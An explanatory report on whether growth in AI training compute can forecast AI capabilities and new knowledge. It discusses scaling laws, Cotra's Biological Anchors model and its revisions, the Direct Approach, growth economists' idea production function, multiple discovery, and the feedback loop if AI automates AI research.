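# Can growth in computing power forecast technological progress and new knowledge?

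## What is being forecast, and from what

Forecasting technology from computing power means using growth in the computing power engineers can buy to predict what machines will be able to do, and sometimes what people will come to know. In artificial intelligence (AI), that growth has been unusually steady. The computation used to train the largest AI models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and the human authors checked. Five more years at that pace would multiply it by about 1,000 to 7,800. What can we predict from that about what people will know by then?

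Some forecasters think growth in computing power can be used to predict a good deal, including roughly when machines will be able to do most human intellectual work. Others, following the philosopher Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch, think it can be used to predict very little, because progress depends on ideas that nobody has had yet. The two groups are often arguing about different things, since "the future of AI" covers several quantities and events. A trend can be good evidence about one of these and no evidence about another.

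### The terms

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run an AI system. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. People also use the word for the chips and data centres themselves, and engineers rate chips in FLOP per second, which measures speed rather than a total. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that tracks such figures, estimates that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. The highest estimate so far in Our World in Data's charts of Epoch's database is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 3,000 times as much, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra of September 2026.

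Published growth rates differ a little because they cover different sets of models. Our World in Data finds 4.3-fold annual growth since 2010 among "notable" models, such as those that set a new record or found wide use. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports fivefold annual growth since 2020 for the largest language models, or a doubling every 5.2 months.

Developers publish some of these totals. Epoch's staff estimate the others from the size of the model and its training data, from the number of chips and how long they ran, or, when details are scarce, from the model's test scores. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, even the confident estimates may be off by a factor of three either way, and the speculative ones by a factor of 31. About half of the notable models have no figure, including many of the newest leading ones. For a quantity that grows fivefold a year, a threefold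 error amounts to about eight months of growth and a 31-fold error to a little over two years, so the long-term trend is still clear. However, the estimates that Epoch infers from test scores can't be used as evidence that compute predicts test scores.

During training, a developer's computers adjust a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the model gets better at predicting the examples in its data. Running the finished model to answer a question is called inference. Forecasters need to distinguish the two because developers can use compute for either. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, developers have made large gains by having models write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps use extra compute during inference, which a forecaster who looks only at training totals will miss.

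Algorithmic progress means better methods, which let developers reach the same performance with less compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence assessment guided by more than 100 experts, estimates these gains at roughly two- to sixfold a year. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 but scores higher on a range of tests. Forecasters often multiply this gain by the growth in raw compute and call the product effective compute. But each improvement in method began as a new idea, so anyone who extends the effective compute curve is assuming that people will keep having new ideas.

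A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known scoring. MMLU, one of the best known, covers 57 academic and professional subjects. GPT-3 scored about 44 percent on it in 2020, and several models had passed 86 percent by 2024. Human experts score about 90 percent.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, loosely, a system with the full range of human intellectual abilities, but people disagree on a more precise definition. Sarma and colleagues mean a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it in its glossary as a system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. In a talk summarized in the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, Deutsch took the more radical view that AGIs are people, and that an AI, as a computer program,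 is the opposite of an AGI.

The wording of a question can move a forecast by decades. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would outperform humans at every task, and the median forecast was a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked about full automation of labour, the median date was 2116.

### Six things one might forecast

People extend the compute trend towards at least six different targets.

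1. The amount of compute itself. In 2024 Epoch AI took GPT-3's total, grew it fourfold a year on paper, and got 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023 and 4 × 10²⁵ for December 2023. Its estimates for the two very large models that came out in those months, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, are 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵. That was a check after the fact. Looking forward, Epoch AI has projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Such a forecast is largely a forecast of budgets, since most of the growth since 2010 Epoch AI puts down to increased spending. Training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year, and chip performance per dollar only about 1.5-fold.

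2. A model's prediction error. A language model's basic training consists of guessing the next piece of text, and its error has fallen along a regular curve as compute and data have grown. Researchers call a formula fitted to that curve a scaling law. With one in hand, a developer can train a few small models and estimate how well a model ten times the size will guess, before paying for it. The estimate concerns average guessing over a great mass of text. Whether the larger model will be able to do some particular thing, such as check a proof, is a further question.

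3. A score on an existing test. Experts in a study by the Forecasting Research Institute gave even odds that AI would reach 55 percent by 2027, and 75 percent by 2030, on the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics. Here the questions already exist and so does the marking scheme. Scores can still jump where the underlying error falls smoothly. Models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, an episode that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes among its reasons for thinking specific capabilities hard to anticipate.

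4. The date on which someone solves a named problem. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematical questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of the experts gave an 81 percent chance that AI would solve one of them by 2040, and another quarter gave only 30 percent. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive belong under this heading too. People know, more or less, what they are waiting for, and they do not know how to build it.

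5. The content of a discovery that nobody has conceived. Most leading AI models now use a design called the transformer, which researchers published in 2017 and whose "attention" mechanism works out which words in a passage matter most for understanding the others. A forecaster in 2010 could reasonably have said that translation software would improve. To forecast the transformer, the same forecaster would have had to describe how it works, and the field would then have had it seven years early.

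6. The effects on society. The median expert in that 2025 survey expected AI to rank by 2040 as something like a "technology of the century". Effects of this sort depend on who adopts a technology and how fast, as well as on what it can do. American factories took two to four decades to get broad productivity gains out of electricity. For this reason, Sarma and colleagues point out, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

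Sarma and colleagues also grade several of these signals, rating compute trends highly robust, the continuation of scaling laws moderately robust, and specific AGI dates and economic forecasts weak. The grades measure how consistent and independent each signal is, and explicitly do not measure how accurate the resulting dates will be. Their table does not include the content of future discoveries.

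People also extrapolate from things other than compute, and it is easy to lose track of which one a forecast uses. A scaling law relates error to compute directly, but many other trends track change over time. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, above the trend line for earlier reasoning models. Such a trend reflects compute, better methods, better data and whatever else changed over the same period, so it could continue for a while even if compute stalled, or bend while compute kept growing. The FrontierMath and Millennium Prize figures are experts' judgements, and each expert may have given compute a lot of weight or hardly any.

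### Rate, date and content

This report distinguishes three kinds of forecast about discovery. A rate forecast predicts how fast discoveries will come, but not which ones. A date forecast predicts when someone will solve a particular problem that people can already state. A content forecast predicts what the discovery will be.

Patent offices rely on rate forecasts. An office can estimate how many applications will arrive next year, and hire enough examiners to review them, without knowing what any application will describe.

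Suppose mathematicians keep a list of 100 open problems and have solved about five a year for a long time. If the pace holds, they will solve about 25 in the next five years. For any particular problem, the record gives only a probability that it will be solved in that time, about one in four, assuming nothing marks it out as easier or harder than the rest. The record cannot be used to predict what the proofs will contain. A discovery that answers a question nobody has thought to ask is not on the list, so its date cannot be forecast, though it might still be included in next year's count of discoveries.

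A particular weakness of rate forecasts is that someone has to decide what counts as one discovery. A count that gives general relativity the same weight as a minor lemma can rise steadily while the discoveries people care about come faster or stop.

### Who claims what

The compute extrapolators include Epoch AI and the builders of several models of AI timelines. Epoch AI has called compute its best predictor of broad AI capabilities. The extrapolators claim to forecast compute, prediction error and, with wider margins of error, test scores. Many also assign probabilities to dates for AGI. In the most influential attempt, the 2020 Biological Anchors model, Ajeya Cotra compared the compute that developers would be able to afford with estimates of what the human brain uses. Her median date was about 2050, which she has since moved earlier. The method does not require knowing what future discoveries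 will be, and Epoch expected its compute trend to last only "absent new bottlenecks or large breakthroughs".

Growth economists such as Charles Jones of Stanford treat new ideas as a product of research effort. They make claims about the rate of progress, based on estimates of how much effort each further step takes. Tom Davidson's 2023 model applies a similar approach to AI. In it, machines gradually take over the work of human researchers, which speeds up the research that improves the machines.

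Popper argued that nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge, since to predict an idea one would already need to have it. This rules out forecasts of the content of new ideas and threatens forecasts of social effects that depend on them. Deutsch, a quantum-computing pioneer at Oxford, builds on Popper and distinguishes prediction from prophecy. *Against Bayesianism*, Walker's interview with him, opens with a question about that distinction: "what separates empty prophecy from legitimate prediction?" Both thinkers can accept that next year's training runs will be larger, or that scores on an existing test will rise, but Deutsch denies that such things bear on AGI. The points listed from his talk include that AGI is inevitable but very hard, that there is no sign it is imminent, and that progress in AI is not progress in AGI.

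Some AI researchers reach part of that conclusion for a different reason. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, argues that current language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because they lack, among other things, an internal model of the world and the ability to plan. On this view, more compute may continue to lower prediction error and raise test scores, but AGI would still require a new design. LeCun has nevertheless given a timeline, saying in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", with a real chance that it would take much longer.

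Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, also rejects using compute to predict when AGI will arrive, and published a critique of Cotra's model in 2021. He does not conclude that AGI is far away, because he thinks that not knowing the date is no more reason to be confident it will come late than to be confident it will come early.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who have described AI as a "normal technology", focus mainly on the last target on the list, AI's effects on society. They expect institutions, regulation and the slow reorganisation of work to set the pace of those effects, so even a correct forecast of capability would leave their timing uncertain.

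## The case for forecasting AI from compute

The argument for forecasting AI from compute starts with the history of the field. Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training a program by trial, error and reward), wrote in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that the biggest lesson of 70 years of AI research was that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective".

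His reason was the falling price of computation. Researchers usually design a system for the computers they have. On a fixed machine, the obvious way to improve a program is to build in what experts know about the problem, and this helps for a while. But a few years later much more compute is available, and a simpler program that can use it overtakes the one built on expert knowledge.

Sutton's first example is chess, where the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had spent years encoding human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In a US government speech recognition competition in the 1970s, systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did far more calculation. Computer vision researchers have replaced hand-designed edge detectors with neural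 networks that learn from examples.

Search and learning are the two methods that, according to Sutton, seem to keep improving however much compute they get. People still had to invent the versions that won. Hidden Markov models, the statistical method behind the speech result, and programs that learn by playing against themselves were both once new ideas. The history supports the claim that the ideas that last are those that turn extra compute into better performance, but it doesn't show how fast performance will improve or when advances will arrive. Finding the rate required measuring how much a system improves when its compute increases.

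### Scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) made that measurement in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss, measured in nats, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to guessing among e², or about 7.4, equally likely tokens.

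The team trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable weights) on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. If the developer divides the compute well between a bigger model and more data, they found, the loss follows a power law:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant fitted to the results. Similar laws hold for the number of parameters, with an exponent of 0.076, and for the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.095. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such exponents mean diminishing returns, since doubling model size or data reduces the loss by only a few percent. The details of a model's design mattered much less than its size. When Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of width to depth 40-fold, the loss changed by only a few percent, which is roughly what one would expect from Sutton's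 lesson.

If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, it grows by 4.5⁴, or about 410-fold, in four years. Since 410 to the power of −0.050 is 0.74, the formula predicts that the loss will fall by 26 percent. That percentage applies to the whole loss because the formula contains no minimum. The formula can't hold forever, because even the largest model couldn't predict every word of an unseen text. Some loss must therefore remain, and Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curve would have to flatten before it reached zero.

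Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the minimum into the formula:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training data. More compute reduces the second and third terms but not E.

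Hoffmann and colleagues also corrected the advice on how to divide compute between model size and data. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so with fixed compute, a bigger model means less data. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Kaplan's team had used the same learning-rate schedule (the plan for shrinking weight adjustments during training) for every run, which made shorter runs perform worse than they could have. Many of its models were also very small.

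Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their result. DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. The new law implied that a model a quarter of that size, trained on over four times as much text, would do better for the same compute. The team trained such a model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks, including MMLU, where it scored more than seven percentage points higher. This is strong evidence for compute forecasting, since the team used a curve fitted to small runs to correctly predict the result of a large one. But Chinchilla's improvement was also a case of algorithmic progress, which a forecast extending the 2020 curve would have missed.

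The corrected law also had errors. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of the dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. The original fitting program had stopped too early. The published error margins were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs, and the fitted values implied about 70 tokens of data per parameter, although Chinchilla itself had used 20. The new fit, with E = 1.82, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, is consistent with the ratio of 20.

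With these values, the part of the loss above the minimum is proportional to compute to the power of −0.178, if the developer divides the compute well. The same 410-fold increase removes about 66 percent of that part. For a model like Chinchilla, the formula gives a loss of 1.974, of which only 0.157 is above the minimum. With 410 times the compute, the loss would be 1.871, which is about 5 percent lower. The 2020 formula predicts a 26 percent fall. Guessing the next token would go from being as hard as choosing among 7.2 equally likely tokens to choosing among 6.5, and the minimum is 6.2.

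Neither formula predicts what the model will be able to do at a loss of 1.871, so a forecaster who wants a date for AGI has to get that prediction from another source.

### How a forecaster gets a date

The usual calculation multiplies three quantities to get the effective compute of the largest training run in a given year:

effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × gain from better methods since a base year

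The forecaster then assumes a requirement, the amount of compute that would be enough to train the system using the base year's methods. The forecast date is the first year in which effective compute reaches the requirement. Since nobody knows the requirement, the forecaster spreads probability over many possible values. The chance that the system is affordable by 2040, for instance, is the probability that the requirement is no higher than effective compute in 2040.

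The best-known version is Cotra's Biological Anchors report, written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* goes through it step by step. Cotra wanted to forecast "transformative AI", a model that, run in many copies, would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. To estimate how much computation this would require, she treated the human brain as proof that some amount of computation can produce general intelligence, and asked how much it had taken to "train" the brain. There are several ways to count that, and each gives one anchor.

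The lifetime anchor is the amount of computation one brain performs between birth and age 32. Cotra raised the raw figure because human-made machines are generally less efficient than their natural counterparts. The evolution anchor is the amount of computation performed by all nervous systems since the first neurons, assuming that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode worm. The genome anchor assumes a model that runs at the speed of the brain and has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

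The remaining three anchors assume a neural network with about the brain's processing power and use scaling laws to estimate how much data it would need. They differ in the effective horizon length, Cotra's term for roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. This is about a second for a model learning to guess the next word, but could be months for one learning to run a research project. Cotra considered the horizon length the largest source of uncertainty in her report.

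She also assumed that the price of compute would halve about every 2.5 years and that better methods would halve the compute needed every two to three years. From 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to a limit of 1 percent of the GDP of the largest national economy. Together, these rates increase effective compute about 2.5-fold a year.

The table gives Cotra's median requirement for each anchor and the weight she put on it. The last two columns are a simplified calculation that starts from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and assumes constant growth of either 2.5-fold or 10.7-fold a year. The higher rate is one estimate of actual growth after 2020.

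| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight | Year reached at 2.5-fold | Year reached at 10.7-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 2031 | 2024 |
| Network, horizon up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% | 2041 | 2028 |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% | 2044 | 2029 |
| Network, 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2048 | 2031 |
| Network, 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% | 2054 | 2033 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2064 | 2037 |

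Cotra put the other 10 percent of the weight on the possibility that all the anchors are far too low. Her full model, which includes the spending limit and faster growth before 2025, gave about an 8 percent chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. She rounded the median to 2050.

The table also shows why the large uncertainty about the compute requirement affected the forecast less than one might expect. The lowest and highest anchors differ by a factor of ten trillion, but when effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the forecast date by only two and a half years. At 10.7-fold growth, the same error moves the date by about one year, and all six anchors fall between 2024 and 2037. An error in the growth rate matters much more because it compounds every year.

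### What happened to the 2050 median

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave a 15 percent chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050. Her 2020 estimate for 2036 was about 15 percent. One reason for the change was that she now counted AI able to automate most AI research as transformative, since it would soon produce the remaining capabilities. That made the anchors with short horizons more plausible. Progress on several benchmarks had also been faster than forecasters expected.

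By 2026 even that looked slow. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the 2020 assumptions with what followed, using a 2025 analysis by John Crox of Epoch AI's data. Cotra had expected effective compute, which combines raw compute with algorithmic progress, to grow about 3.6-fold a year in this period, but it grew 10.7-fold. Raw compute alone grew about 3.6-fold a year. She was close on spending and the price of compute, but she left out the lengthening of training runs, which added a little. Her largest error was in algorithmic progress, which she had put at about 1.3-fold a year and which turned out to be about threefold.

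Cotra's estimate came mainly from one study of image recognition. In that study, the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 model, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress than that, because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at a transformative model that nobody has built. Her argument was reasonable, but she should have assumed faster progress instead. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and hard ones. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by then.

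When Crox put the newer figures into a successor to Cotra's model, its date for AGI moved to about 2030. Astral Codex Ten counts this as a success for the method because most of the error came from one bad number, and Cotra's more contested assumptions (that progress would come from scaling, and that forecasters could measure it in effective compute) have held up well. I would add that it is easier for a method to be nearly right after someone corrects its inputs than to be nearly right in advance.

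### The Direct Approach

Cotra's anchors drew much criticism for their biology. In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI published an alternative, the Direct Approach. Sarma and colleagues class it with the compute-based models but note that it does not use biological reference points. It derives the compute requirement from the scaling law instead.

The reasoning is that if a model could write scientific papers that experts could not tell from real ones, it could do the intellectual work that goes into such papers. The scaling law indicates how hard it is to tell the two apart. Each token gives an ideal judge, on average, evidence equal to the model's loss above the minimum, which is 0.157 nats for Chinchilla. A judge who wants odds of 100 to 1 needs 4.6 nats, or only about 30 tokens.

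For the judge to need a full paper of 10,000 tokens, the loss above the minimum would have to fall about 340-fold, to 0.00046. With the exponent of 0.178, this would take roughly 10¹⁴ times as much compute as Chinchilla, or 10³⁸ FLOP. Human experts need more text than an ideal judge to reach the same confidence. If they need 50 times as much, the compute required drops to about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

Those inputs are only illustrative, but they show that the uncertainty has moved into a guess about human readers. Changing that one guess moves the requirement by more than nine orders of magnitude, which is most of the distance between Cotra's lifetime and evolution anchors. The calculation also applies the scaling law far outside the range in which anyone has tested it. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate the minimum loss with a standard error of 0.03, about 65 times the gap that the model would have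 to reach in the first case.

Barnett and Besiroglu's method is best read as giving an upper limit on the compute needed, since a model might do good science without imitating the way scientists write. Epoch AI makes a similar point in defence of Cotra. Training one enormous model with existing methods is the brute-force approach, and AI will arrive sooner if researchers find a better one. This defence holds only if the brute-force approach would work.

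More recent models estimate the compute requirement from AI performance. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates how much effective compute an "automated coder" would need by using time horizons, the lengths of the software tasks that AI systems can complete. It defines an automated coder as an AI that a leading developer would rather keep than its human software engineers. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Cotra has also continued to underestimate AI progress. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she reported in March that the software forecasts she had made in January for the year already seemed much too conservative.

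### Current growth and its limits

Estimates of growth in raw compute agree fairly well, at about four- to sixfold a year. Estimates of algorithmic progress vary much more, from two- to sixfold a year. Over six years, that range compounds to between 64-fold and about 47,000-fold.

This makes it hard to place even today's models on Cotra's scale. Training GPT-6 Astra took about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If methods have improved threefold a year since 2020, that is equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods, which is well past the lifetime anchor and a little over two orders of magnitude short of the next one. The low and high estimates of algorithmic progress give 6 × 10²⁸ and 4 × 10³¹ FLOP.

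How long raw compute can keep growing depends on money, chips, electricity and data.

Money is probably the nearest limit. Cotra's spending limit, 1 percent of US GDP, is now roughly $300 billion. If training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year, the cost of a run would grow from $1 billion to that limit in about four and a half years. Sarma and colleagues report that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta already invest more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure, though this pays for all their data centres, not one model. They also warn against treating the investment as independent evidence that AGI is near, because the companies spending the most often make the boldest claims about when it will arrive, and each may be investing mainly from fear of falling behind.

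Chips could become a limit in two ways. Their price could stop falling, but Cotra allowed for a millionfold improvement first, which would take 50 years at her rate. Supply is the more immediate concern. A chip factory costs billions of dollars and is hard to hide, as a commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* pointed out, so governments could restrict compute.

Electricity use rises when compute grows faster than chips' energy efficiency. If chips did 1.5 times as much work per unit of energy each year, 4.5-fold annual growth in compute would triple the energy needed for the largest training run every year and multiply it by 81 in four years. Developers can spread the energy use over a longer run, but a model that takes years to train will be out of date when it is finished.

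The scaling law itself implies a limit set by the supply of data. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a run of 1.75 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need 292 trillion tokens to make the best use of its compute. At 4.5-fold annual growth, the largest runs would reach that size about two years after GPT-6 Astra. Another commenter on Cotra's update cited a 2022 estimate of only about 3.2 trillion tokens of publicly available text. Developers can work around this by using text written by other models, audio and video, or by training a larger model on less data, which uses compute less efficiently. The formula was fitted to runs that mostly used each text once, so it is a poor guide to how well these substitutes work.

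Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) expected growth in compute to start slowing around 2029. A slowdown would change how the probability of AGI is spread across years, as well as its expected date. While compute grows fast, each year's growth covers a large share of the amounts AGI might require, so the chance of reaching the required amount that year is high. If spending levels off before AGI arrives, each later year covers much less of that range, and the yearly chance falls. Cotra's 2022 probabilities follow this pattern, rising by over three percentage points a year between 2030 and 2036 and by under two a year from then until 2050.

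### The objection about future ideas

Critics object that the two most important inputs, the compute required for AGI and the rate of algorithmic progress, are guesses about ideas nobody has had yet. To estimate the compute requirement, forecasters assume that methods from the base year would produce AGI at some size. If AGI needs an idea missing from those methods, no amount of compute is enough and forecasters cannot calculate a date. They also assume a steady supply of new ideas when they project algorithmic progress. Forecasters can measure compute well, which can make the rest of the calculation look better founded than it is.

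Cotra and other forecasters reply that they express this ignorance as wide probability distributions. Her estimate of the compute required ranged over more than 13 orders of magnitude, and the middle 80 percent of her dates ran from 2031 to after 2100. Someone who refuses to give a distribution still has to make decisions, and will usually base them on an unstated guess about the date. Writing the guess down lets other people find mistakes in it, as Crox did.

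This reply is right about the requirement but much weaker on algorithmic progress. Cotra gave the requirement a wide distribution but used single values for the main growth rates. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research said this made the model's results overconfident. Cotra herself had written, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". As a result, the model's distribution for AGI's arrival was wide but mostly too late, with less than a 10 percent chance of AGI by the time many forecasters now expect it. In his 2021 critique, Yudkowsky had raised the possibility that new methods would make the whole calculation irrelevant and bring AGI earlier.

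A wider distribution for algorithmic progress would have helped, and later forecasters can easily add one, but it is harder to say what they should base it on. Cotra distinguished steady, incremental improvements from breakthroughs that make an impossible training run feasible. Forecasters can estimate a rate for incremental improvements because many small ones can add up to a fairly regular total. Breakthroughs don't average out this way, so a forecaster who gives one a 10 percent chance has little to check that number against.

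## Forecasting the rate of discovery from research effort

Economists who study growth faced the problem of predicting new ideas long before AI forecasters did. Living standards rise mostly because people find better ways of doing things, and nobody can say beforehand what those ways will be. Economists therefore forecast the rate of discovery rather than its content. Similarly, the owner of a fishing fleet can't know which fish the boats will catch, but if twice as many boats go out, the catch will probably be larger. It will be less than twice as large if they all fish the same water, and next year's catch will depend on how many fish are left.

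### The idea production function

Charles Jones put this into an equation in his 1995 paper *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*:

ΔA = δ × L^λ × A^φ

A is the stock of ideas, measured by how much people can produce with them. ΔA is what researchers add to the stock in a year, and L is the number of researchers.

The exponent λ measures crowding among researchers. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of discovery. If it is 0.5, doubling the rate takes four times as many researchers, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect the rate of new ones. They can raise it, as the microscope did in biology, or lower it by using up the easy finds. The constant δ covers everything else that affects the rate.

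Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

ΔA / A = δ × L^λ / A^β, where β = 1 − φ

When β is above zero, each further percent of growth takes more research than the last. Earlier models set β to zero, which meant that a fixed number of researchers would keep an economy growing at a constant rate forever, and more researchers would make it grow faster. Jones pointed out that the United States had about five times as many scientists and engineers doing research in the late 1980s as in 1950, but its economy wasn't growing any faster.

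Suppose λ is 1, β is 3, today's A is 1, and 100 researchers currently raise productivity by 2 percent a year. If the number of researchers stays at 100, A³ rises by 0.06 a year and reaches 4 after 50 years. A is then 1.59, and growth has fallen by three quarters, to 0.5 percent a year. To keep growth at 2 percent for 50 years, the number of researchers has to rise by 6 percent a year, to roughly 2,000.

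### How much harder ideas get

Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured these diminishing returns in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They defined research productivity as the growth rate of some output divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. They calculated that number by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker, so it also reflects money spent on laboratory equipment.

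Moore's law is a well-known case of falling research productivity, the growth achieved per unit of research effort. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or grew 35 percent a year, from the early 1970s into the 2010s. By the end, sustaining that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as at the start, so research productivity fell by about 7 percent a year. For the US economy as a whole, the output of research is measured by growth in total factor productivity, the part of production that more workers and more machines don't account for. That growth has slowed since the 1930s while research effort has risen about 23-fold, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years.

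These figures give a β of about 0.2 for chips and about 3 for the US economy if λ is 1 in Jones's equation, so the worked example above roughly matches the US economy. A writer at Nintil, a research blog, describes the finding as a rising cost for the same yearly progress, and mentions a 2020 follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund that applied the method outside the United States.

"Harder" here means that each percent of growth takes more research effort. A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* reasonably asked why steady exponential growth should be the benchmark. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, so if we count transistors added instead of percentage growth, each researcher was adding well over 100,000 times as many at the end as at the start. Both measures are valid, but a forecaster has to use one consistently. Percentage growth is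 easier to extrapolate because it stayed nearly constant for decades.

### Discoveries that several people make at once

The rate of discovery can depend on research effort even if nobody can foresee which ideas individual minds will produce. One kind of evidence for this is how often several people have the same idea. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus, natural selection and the telephone. They concluded that once a culture has the necessary ingredients, somebody will put them together.

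By 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton had studied 264 cases of multiple discovery, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and 34 had four or more. He thought multiple discovery was the normal pattern in science, and that many discoveries seemed to be exceptions only because the other researchers stopped when they heard they had been beaten.

That may be too strong. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 people each reaching at random for one of 1,000 ripe apples. By chance alone, two people would reach for the same apple in 184 cases, three in 61, and four or more in 19. Merton's record is similar but has more of the large groups. But 368 apples, more than a third, would go untouched. So we would expect multiple discoveries if many people search among things within reach, and they don't show that any particular discovery was bound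 to come when it did.

Gregor Mendel published the laws of inheritance in 1866, and biologists mostly ignored them. In 1900 Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns independently reported the same results. If their reports show that the field was ready for the discovery, the 34-year delay still needs explaining. People usually identify the ingredients a discovery needed only after it has been made, which is too late for a forecast. Simultaneous invention is decent evidence for forecasting the rate of discovery, weaker evidence for forecasting dates, and no help in forecasting what will be discovered, because anyone who could describe the idea beforehand would already have discovered it.

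### When AI systems do the research

In Jones's equation, L is a number of people, and compute doesn't appear. If AI systems can do research, compute matters too, because a developer with more chips can run more copies of a model. Better software also lets the same chips run more copies, which can then look for still better software.

This loop speeds up if the extra labour outweighs diminishing returns. If AI does all the research, the number of chips is fixed, and L rises in proportion to A, then the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). It therefore rises over time if λ is larger than β. Researchers write the ratio λ/β as r, so the condition is that r is greater than 1.

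For the US economy, r is only about a third, but it seems to be higher for AI software. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a review of the evidence, cites central estimates by Ho and Whitfill of 1.2 to 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. If λ is 1, each doubling of software efficiency takes 11 percent less time than the one before when r is 1.2, and 28 percent less when r is 1.9. If r were 0.7, each doubling would take 35 percent longer. A modest error in r can therefore change the forecast from an acceleration to a slowdown. According to the review, the estimates rest on limited data and simplified models.

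AI doesn't yet do all the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better technology. Greater efficiency raises the amount of AI research a given stock of chips can supply, much as population growth supplies more researchers. Greater capability shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Both matter because research tasks depend on each other. For example, extra AI programmers don't help much if they all have to wait for a person to decide what to try next.

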